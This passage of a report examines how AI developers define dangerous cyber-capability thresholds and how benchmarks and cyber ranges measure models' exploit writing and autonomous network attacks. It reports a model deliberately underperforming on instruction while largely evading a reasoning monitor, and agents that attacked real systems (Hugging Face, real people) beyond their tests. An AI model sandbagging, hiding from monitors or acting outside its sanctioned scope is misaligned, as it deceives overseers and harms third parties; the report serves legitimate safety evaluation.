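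The word "novel" in the second alternative requires the most judgement. OpenAI's examples are attacks that use new zero-days or new ways of controlling infected machines. An otherwise routine break-in could qualify if one new flaw is enough to make a strategy novel. If the whole plan has to be new, experts must compare it with every attack they know of, and they can't know about unpublished attacks. The other parts of this alternative are easier to test because testers control how much the model is told and can see whether it finished the attack.

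Under its rules, OpenAI may treat a model as having reached a threshold if it cannot rule that out, as it did provisionally with Astra in August. This reduces the danger of an ambiguous definition but doesn't remove it, since someone still has to decide what evidence would show that a model is below the threshold.

### The case for numbers

Several developers describe the uplift that concerns them as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum admits that these words require developers to use judgement and make companies difficult to compare. Amazon's threshold, for example, specifies an attacker with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations and a baseline of publicly available research and tools, but not how much help is material. If such a person needs four weeks to write an exploit, the wording doesn't show whether a model would have to cut that to three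 weeks or to two days to reach the threshold.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

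Stelling and colleagues define a risk tolerance as a maximum probability and severity of harm. OpenAI gives a figure for severity but not for probability. Its governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but their descriptions contain no numbers.

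The study's percentages cover all catastrophic risks, not just cyber, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that written commitments may differ from practice. They measured the companies against an ideal that one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped to develop. They also calculated that a company adopting the best practice found among its peers would score 54% overall, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting tolerances. Developers could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another, but none of them has worked out how to analyse and evaluate risk well.

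Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, but they object that outsiders cannot predict what a company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. They also accept that a measurable condition can be qualitative. For instance, an outsider can check Meta's requirement that a network be fully patched, even though it contains no number.

### Would fixed numbers work?

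One argument against fixed numerical thresholds is that they soon become obsolete, and scores on cyber tests have risen very quickly. OpenAI reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. A 60% threshold set in August would have been passed by November. Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination, and built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

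These cases show that particular tests stop being useful over time, but they don't rule out a lasting numerical standard. OpenAI already uses numerical thresholds in biology, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how it sets them. For three of its four tests of a model's ability to help with known biological threats, the indicative threshold is roughly the 80th-percentile score among the experts tested. The fourth threshold is based on the experts' most common answers.

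| Biology test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds once OpenAI counted refusals as successes, and as a precaution the company treated it as High. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests because they may have become too easy. It could replace them and keep the same standard, performance at the level of a good human expert. A comparable standard for hacking would need regular updating, because defences change and today's advanced skill may become routine, but developers would update the tests more often than the standard.

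The table also shows that using numbers still requires judgement. On tacit knowledge, Astra's raw score fell short but its adjusted score passed comfortably, so the result depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. An outsider who disagrees with OpenAI's choice can at least see it and recalculate.

The other argument is that developers would game a published number. On most benchmarks, gaming means inflating the score, for example by training on the answers. But a developer trying to avoid extra safeguards would want its model to score below the danger threshold, so training on the answers would work against it by causing a false alarm. The developer could instead lower the score by choosing unusually hard tasks, supplying poor tools, allowing few attempts or counting refusals as failures.

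A capable model might also underperform deliberately without being told to. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions on which it had underperformed. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would underperform unprompted, but it does show that a low score can understate a model's ability.

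All these tricks would work just as well against a threshold written in words, because judging whether a model has reached it depends on the same tests. Vague wording also lets a developer wait for the results before deciding what "many" means. OpenAI seems to have interpreted the wording cautiously for Astra, but a company under more commercial pressure could interpret it leniently without visibly breaking its policy. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. An explicit figure would make such changes easier to notice.

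A developer could reduce both problems by committing to a procedure for choosing tests, rather than to a particular test. In a hypothetical example, an outside group would choose ten widely used products after the model had finished training. The model would reach the threshold if it produced working zero-day exploits for the current versions of five of them, with no human help after the first instruction and no more than $20,000 of computing for each. New products and versions would keep the test up to date, and the developer couldn't choose easy conditions.

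The figure of five would still be somewhat arbitrary, and it wouldn't measure how much harm the exploits could do. It would work better as a reason to investigate a model than as proof that the model is dangerous. OpenAI's governance framework already treats test scores this way, in that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. A developer could publish the number that triggers an investigation and leave the final decision to experts, much as OpenAI does in biology.

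## How are single hacking skills measured?

Regardless of how a developer words its threshold, much of its evidence comes from tests of single skills, such as finding a flaw or writing an exploit for one. Researchers call a standard set of such tests a benchmark. Hacking benchmarks range from written questions to attacks on real phones. More realistic benchmarks are harder to build, and their scores are harder to interpret.

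### Questions and puzzles

Question sets are the least realistic tests. The model answers multiple-choice questions, such as which coding mistake lets an attacker overwrite a program's memory. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks models' scores on dangerous abilities, lists one such set, WMDP-Cyber, among the established benchmarks. These tests are easy to run, but they don't require the model to carry out any part of an attack, so a model that could describe every stage of the freight company's break-in might still be unable to carry out the first.

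In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model receives a computer with hacking tools and a deliberately vulnerable target, such as a website with a badly built login page. The model succeeds if it submits the flag, a string of characters hidden in the target. Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 of these tasks from professional hacking competitions.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, described how recent models did on Cybench. The models quickly solved tasks of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). They often succeeded at the first try or not at all, because they rarely recovered from an error. These results were out of date by September, when GPT-6 Astra could solve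 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

Liu and colleagues treat capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) as evidence about uplift because the tasks match the separate skills an attacker needs. However, no human attacker takes part in the challenges.

Since OpenAI's CTF scores rose steeply in 2025, some suites have become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on small tasks in both attacking networks and finding and exploiting flaws. On evading detection, Astra averaged 52% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 51%. An average across all three skills would hide the lower evasion score, although evasion is the skill that helps intruders most.

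A CTF also leaves out much of what makes a real attack hard. The target is usually small, and nobody is defending it. It is also guaranteed to have a usable flaw, whereas the group attacking the freight company might have spent a week on a gateway that had none.

### Reproducing known flaws

Benchmarks built from real software avoid some of this artificiality. CyberGym contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects. The model receives the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The main measure of success is whether the input crashes the program, which can be checked automatically.

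*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that the best result CyberGym's creators measured was 20%. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, had reached 85.6%. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the general version of GPT-5.5.

A crash shows that the model reached the flaw, but most attackers want control of the system. An attacker who crashed the freight company's gateway would stop staff from logging in until it restarted, but would still be outside the network.

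### Building exploits for known flaws

ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether a model can go from triggering a software flaw to controlling the machine. Both use flaws that the software's makers have already fixed, and the model attacks the old, unpatched version, as the gang did with the freight company's gateway.

ExploitBench consists of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a description, the patch, the full source code and debugging tools, but no working exploit. It gets 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action. V8's normal defences stay on, including the heap sandbox, which confines web pages' data to one region of memory.

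Lee and Brumley define 16 abilities, arranged in five tiers, and record which of them the model demonstrates instead of scoring each attempt as a pass or fail. To test whether an exploit can read protected memory, for example, the grading program hides a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The program repeats each check three times, with a different memory layout each time, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address fails.

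The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in the main experiment of May 2026. Each model had three runs per flaw, and Lee and Brumley counted a stage as reached if the model reached it in any run.

| What the model achieved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
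| Gained some control of memory inside the heap sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gained some access to memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available, completed 18 exploits in the test, while Opus 4.7 completed none. If the test had stopped at crashes, Opus 4.7 would have looked about two-thirds as capable as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed one exploit in a separate experiment, when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool.

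Mythos Preview's runs cost an average of $204 each. With three runs on each of 41 flaws, that comes to about $1,400 for every flaw it fully exploited. Even at this success rate, the model produced exploits for far less than the $10,000 Google offers to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws.

Lee and Brumley don't ask the model to take an attacker's next steps, which include writing a harmful payload, hiding from security software and making the exploit work without knowing the exact version of V8. An attacker would also need another flaw to take over the computer, because code running in V8 normally stays inside the browser's outer sandbox.

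*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 898 real flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not, by default, the patch. To succeed, it must run unauthorised code on a remote target and retrieve a protected flag. A second AI model then reads the record of the attempt to check that the first one used the assigned flaw.

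In the main experiment, also from May 2026, each model had one attempt of up to two hours per flaw, with the main security defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). Wang and colleagues then switched the defences on and repeated only the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120.

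GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in total, but often through a flaw other than the assigned one. Counting those cases as failures makes sense in a test of one skill, but a real attacker could use any flaw that worked. Models can also attack systems outside the test, as OpenAI's models did in July when they broke into Hugging Face while running ExploitGym.

ExploitGym doesn't cover Windows or phones. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, KEX-bench, which includes the Windows kernel but tests only five intermediate steps towards a full exploit.

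### Reading the exploit scores

Scores on both benchmarks rose quickly during 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the September results, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* gives the November results. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with extra training for security work.

| Benchmark | Reported in 2026 | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
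| ExploitBench | September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | Known V8 flaws |
| ExploitBench | September | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | Known V8 flaws, no production safeguards |
| ExploitGym | September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | No six-hour time limit |
| ExploitGym | September | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | No six-hour time limit, no production safeguards |
| ExploitGym | November | GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% | Specified flaw in a remote target |
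| ExploitGym | November | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Specified flaw in a remote target |

These percentages depend on how a company runs the test. In June, Neowin reported that GPT-5.5 Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%, but the June score probably came from an older version of the test. By August, OpenAI was using a new version in a more secure, isolated environment, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber outperforms GPT-5.5 Cyber on it.

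Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 42.4% on ExploitGym, even though OpenAI describes ExploitBench as the harder task. One likely reason is that some of ExploitGym's flaws can't be exploited. Wang and colleagues did not have a working exploit for every task, and all the attempts in their study combined solved 239 tasks, or 27%. GPT-6 Cyber later scored 48.5%, but nobody knows how close that is to the highest possible score. Another possible reason is that Astra had already seen material about the flaws in ExploitBench.

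### Contamination

ExploitBench was at risk of contamination because the security flaws it used and their patches were public, and researchers had published accounts of how to exploit some of them. A model's score could therefore reflect memory as well as skill.

Lee and Brumley guard against memorisation with a grader that changes the memory layout, so a model can't succeed by copying an address from a published exploit. They saw models recall general techniques, much as a human researcher would, rather than reproduce known exploits word for word. But they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation, and a model that remembers which technique worked on a particular flaw has skipped much of the work of exploiting it.

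The 20 flaws in OpenAI's newer test are also in V8, but they became public between June and August 2026, so the training data was less likely to include accounts of them. The final goal is still to run code of the attacker's choosing.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Original ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| 20 recent V8 flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |

The fall from 100% to 39% doesn't prove that Astra had memorised the old answers. OpenAI warns that some of the recent flaws may not allow an attacker to run code under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. To isolate the effect of memory, OpenAI would need old and new flaws of equal difficulty, and nobody has a reliable way to match them.

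The new test showed a larger gap between the two models. On the original benchmark, Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's. On the recent flaws, it was seven times Sol's, although the 300-turn limit exaggerated the difference. Sol scored 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits, which reduces the ratio to about 3.4. The original benchmark left Astra no room to score higher, and may also have given both models credit for things they remembered.

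Astra also found two zero-days in this test, although it was supposed to exploit the flaws it had been given. The test therefore provided evidence about the model's ability to find unknown flaws as well as exploit known ones.

### Finding unknown flaws in real software

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark designed to measure that ability directly. The model attacks a real system, such as a current phone, a database or a router, in which nobody has planted a flaw. Each challenge specifies an environment (the system and its defences), an objective (a security breach, such as reading the phone's contacts) and a configuration (the model's starting access, tools, information and budget). In one challenge, the model must break into a phone, starting from the ability to send it a text message.

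The model isn't told which flaw to look for or whether one exists. It succeeds if it recovers a hidden value that only a real breach would reveal. Irregular also looks for partial progress. For example, it might install an app with a unique name on a phone and give the model access only through the browser. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably seen something the browser should have hidden, even if it never reaches the contacts.

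Irregular has to predict the difficulty of a challenge that has no known solution. It considers factors such as the system's defences, how closely other researchers have already examined the code and how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine. It then places the challenge in one of four difficulty bands and checks the prediction against models' actual results.

In September 2026, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular reported these success rates by band:

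| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are rough predictions. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, whereas accurate predictions would have produced scores that fell steadily from one band to the next. Solving a "Hard" challenge therefore shouldn't count for much by itself. The overall increase is better evidence because both models faced the same challenges.

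The flaws Astra found during these tests varied in severity. One was in a widely used database, including its latest release, and let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. Another let Astra run code through a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, and an attacker would normally need a second flaw to get past it. A third let a phone app with permission only to read text messages alter or delete them. Irregular judged overall that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

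Some FrontierCyber challenges use old versions of software with known flaws, so the total of 86 is not a count of zero-days. The benchmark doesn't yet generally require the model to avoid setting off alarms, though Irregular lists this as a possible extension. A failure is hard to interpret, because the target system may have had no flaw that anyone could have found in the time allowed.

Using current software reduces contamination, but a challenge can become harder if the vendor fixes the flaw or easier if a researcher publishes it. Irregular therefore compares models only if they attempt the same version of the benchmark at the same time. Scores from June and September, for example, can't show how much models improved in between.

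### Measuring ability in human time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress over time with a measure called the cyber time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method.

AISI assigns a human completion time to each task in a set of self-contained hacking problems. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Each model then attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or word fragments) per task. Because of this limit, the results understate what models can do, but they remain comparable over time. AISI uses the success rates to estimate the task length, in human completion time, at which a model would succeed 80% of the time.

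AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in AISI's test set.

A logistic curve, a common choice for data of this kind, shows how such a figure can come from a set of successes and failures:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here P is the probability of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

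t = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

As an invented example, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and b is 1. Its 80% horizon is 16 minutes. If b were 2, success would fall more sharply around the midpoint and the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes. A horizon therefore means little without its success rate. The 80% horizon suits someone who needs a model to be reliable, but an attacker who can tolerate several failures might care more about the 50% horizon, or one at an even lower success rate.

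In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Dividing 12 by the doubling time gives the number of doublings in a year:

- Every 8 months: 2^(12/8) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 times a year
- Every 4.7 months: 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 2^2.55 ≈ 5.9 times a year

A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes after one year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years, it would reach about 2 hours and 9 hours, respectively.

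AISI fitted the trend to only a few models, so it checked how much the estimate depended on each one. Leaving out any single model moved the February estimate of the doubling time to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of roughly 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. The trend doesn't depend on one model, but this check can't detect problems with the tasks themselves, such as human time estimates that are consistently too long.

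### Why the horizon became hard to measure

Soon after the February estimate, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above both trends, so well that AISI could no longer measure their horizons precisely. A benchmark is saturated when, as here, the best models solve so much of it that their scores no longer show how capable they are.

To estimate a horizon, AISI needs tasks long enough for the model to fail at some of them. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. If a model never fails on the longest tasks, the results give a lower bound for its horizon but hardly any upper bound, so a horizon of 15 hours fits them about as well as one of 50.

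Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit causes some of the failures that the calculation needs, so the horizon partly reflects how many tokens AISI lets a model use.

AISI could not tell whether the two models had started a faster trend or were an isolated jump. For further evidence, it used software engineering data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. AISI calculated that this length had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. That agrees fairly well with the February estimate for hacking, but software engineering is a broader skill, so the METR data can't substitute for the hacking measurements AISI lacks.

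The later results for Astra don't fill this gap either. OpenAI and Irregular published success rates on harder tests, which show further progress but not how long a human expert would have needed. To extend its curve, AISI would need many more tasks that take experts days or weeks, and people willing to spend that long on them so it can record human times.

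## Can models carry out a whole attack?

A model can be very good at finding flaws and writing exploits and still fail at a real break-in, because each step of an attack depends on the one before, as it did at the freight company. Testers use a cyber range, a simulated computer network, to find out whether a model can complete the whole sequence by itself.

### How testers build and score a cyber range

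AISI first adapted public CTFs but found them too unrealistic for advanced models, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025). It therefore set out to build its own networks, with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. It added the defensive tools last, and the ranges it used for its results in the first half of 2026 still had none.

In those ranges, AISI's experts connected machines and services and planted vulnerabilities in them, so that each successful step made the next one possible. The model began with access to the network, so the test did not cover breaking in. Its final goal had to be something a program could check, such as a secret that only an attacker in full control could read. The designers also divided the attack into steps so they could see how far the model got even when it failed.

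Testers must also decide how many tokens a model may use. AISI allowed 100 million per run, forty times the limit in its time-horizon tests. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so AISI expected a larger budget to produce better results. AISI later reported that raising such limits changes both how capable the best models appear and how fast they appear to be improving. A range score should therefore be reported with its token budget, and preferably with an estimate of how long a human expert would take.

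### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported. Other models finished it soon after.

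| Model | Tested in 2026 | Runs finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By April | None | About 16 |
| Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring, first test | 2 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

AISI and its American counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model. By then, according to NIST, four publicly released closed-weight models had also finished the range, with the best two succeeding in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

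Finishing an attack is a much stricter test than making progress on one. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run. A model that succeeded at each step with probability p would then finish with probability p³². At 90% per step, it would finish only about 3% of its runs. Finishing 30% would take about 96.3% per step, and finishing 60% about 98.4%. A small gain in per-step reliability can therefore look like a sudden jump when testers count only finished runs.

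Real runs are more complicated than this, since models can retry a step and some steps are harder than others. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps per run. Three runs were complete, so the other seven must have stopped after about 18 steps on average, not much past halfway. Someone who saw only the overall average could wrongly conclude that the model usually gets two-thirds of the way.

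Models with similar scores on single skills can also get quite different results on a range. AISI has a separate set of 95 narrow hacking tasks, and on the expert-level ones GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Yet in May the newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as GPT-5.5. Ten runs each are too few to be sure how large the gap is, and the newer version may also have been better at the narrow tasks. But short tasks barely test a model's ability to plan a long attack and recover from mistakes.

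The institute's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that operates machinery. It has only 7 steps, but no model finished it until May, when the newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. By the calculation above, that is a success rate of about 84% per step, compared with 98% on The Last Ones, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how hard a range is.

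The earlier failures on Cooling Tower were also easy to misread. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure was weak evidence that it couldn't attack that equipment.

Neither range had active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute planned to test this on hardened networks that could detect and respond to attacks in real time.

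### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on the institute's hardest range so far, as does the same team's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The range represents the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers tried to defend it against likely threats and did not deliberately leave a way through. AISI used it to test whether a model could find a path that nobody had planned.

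Several press accounts confuse this range with the earlier one. For example, Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes Zero Energy as an attack on a "small, weakly defended company network". That is AISI's description of The Last Ones, and it makes the new result sound much less significant than it is.

AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, which draws on the technical report, describes three separate "forests", one each for the company's corporate, management and research systems. A forest is a self-contained installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing accounts and permissions. Taking over the corporate forest would not automatically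 give an attacker the research forest, whereas the freight company had a single server that managed every account, so whoever controlled it controlled everything.

The network had other defences too. Administrators did their most sensitive work on a dedicated machine, which made their passwords harder to steal from ordinary machines. The network encrypted or signed its internal traffic to stop an intruder from reading or altering it unnoticed. It also ran endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines.

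Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research forest and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. AISI gave the models this objective and no further guidance.

AISI tested three OpenAI models, all released between July and November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra is the successor to GPT-6 Astra.

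| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (Infobae, *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the budget AISI allowed for The Last Ones.

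The median cost of $168 would buy about forty minutes of a security specialist's time at the $500,000 salary that Google DeepMind's researchers assumed when they priced historical attacks. That figure leaves out some of what an attacker would need, such as the infrastructure to run an attack and the effort of getting past a model's safeguards. But if volume matters as much as skill, the fall in the median cost from $429 to $168 between two versions of a model may be as important as the perfect scores.

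The models also worked in a way that AISI had never seen in its ranges. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. A model can get a long way on a range with a planted route by recognising familiar weaknesses, but here the models had to do original research. AISI takes this as a sign that they can solve unfamiliar problems by themselves.

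This is close to the second half of OpenAI's definition of Critical, which covers novel attacks against hardened targets. The results support OpenAI's decision to classify both Astra models as Critical, as Infobae reports, but people still have to judge whether the models' methods were novel enough and whether a network with some protections missing counts as hardened.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and models solved it the first time it was used. AISI warned that, at this rate, models may be able to solve new ranges before they are finished. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so the range can now distinguish them only by time and cost.

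### How the test conditions affected the result

The most awkward limitation was a misconfigured router. The models were supposed to start outside the network and break into machines at its edge before they could reach anything inside, but the router let them reach protected internal systems straight away. Although they still had no login details, the result gives little evidence of whether they could have got in from outside, which is often where an attack fails. In this respect, Zero Energy was more like the earlier ranges than AISI had intended.

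GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same head start and never succeeded, so the head start doesn't explain the whole result. AISI plans to correct the mistake and test models from starting positions both outside and inside the network. That should show which part of the attack is harder for a model.

AISI also had to turn off some of Windows' protections because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. One was Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. Turning it off could matter a great deal, since stolen login secrets often let an intruder move from one machine to the next, as the administrator's password did at the freight company. The models might have found another way with it on, but the test can't show that they would have.

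The machines lacked software patches released from September 2026 onward. A well-run company would probably have installed some of these by the time AISI published its results, but many others, like the freight company, would not have.

The simulated company, Zero Energy, differed from a real one in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. It was small and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins and security, which a model would have to deal with in a real attack. But an attacker at a real company could also deceive employees or exploit forgotten old systems, and Zero Energy had neither.

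The goal was also narrow, since the models didn't have to steal or encrypt the company's files. Someone who controls the research systems could probably do either, but copying a large amount of data might attract attention. The test also doesn't show what the models would do for an ordinary customer, because AISI ran them with their cyber safeguards disabled.

AISI blocked internet access throughout, which made the task harder because the models couldn't search for information or download tools as an attacker would. This was a sensible precaution, as AISI had disclosed earlier in the year that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

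### The missing defenders

The most serious objection to these tests is that no human defenders took part. Zero Energy had automatic endpoint protection but no security operations centre, the team that watches a company's network for signs of an attack and responds to them. Such a team might have noticed the models' experiments and disconnected the machines they were using. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, so the team would have had a long time to act.

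An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose defenders had a 10% chance in every hour of discovering an attacker and removing it from the network. The probability that an attack lasting t hours would escape them is

P(undetected) = 0.9^t

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at 5.3 hours, would have escaped about 57% of the time. Its median run of 15.4 hours would have escaped about 20% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours about 1% of the time. Both models solved every completed run in AISI's test, but they would have performed very differently against these defenders. A faster model could therefore be more dangerous even if its success rate on an undefended range stayed the same.

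The calculation assumes a constant chance of discovery, but in practice the chance depends on how much noise an attacker makes. Zero Energy gave the models little reason to be quiet, and they might have avoided risky actions if discovery had ended the run. But hiding takes skill and time, and evasion was GPT-6 Astra's weak point in Irregular's small tasks. The results therefore can't show whether the models would have beaten a good security team, or how much trying to hide would have slowed them down.

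Testers could measure this directly on a range by running the same network with a response team, telling the model that discovery means failure, and recording how long it goes undiscovered and how many alarms it sets off. AISI's plans in April included a real-time response of this kind, but Zero Energy still lacks one.

The objection is also weaker for companies that have no such team or whose team goes home at night. An attack that takes five hours could start after everyone has left and finish before they return.

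### A floor for the model, but not for its success in the real world

AISI argues that its results are conservative and, according to the Jakarta Post, says they should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve performance. The models' unfamiliar behaviour also led AISI to believe they could do more than the test showed. AISI therefore doesn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve the range with more time, more compute or a different setup.

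This is a good argument about what the models can do in a network like Zero Energy, but their perfect record doesn't mean they would always succeed against real companies. The faulty router and missing protections made the network easier to attack than AISI had intended, and real defenders could stop an attack that succeeded in the simulation. Models could score lower on a future version of the range without these faults, even if they had improved.

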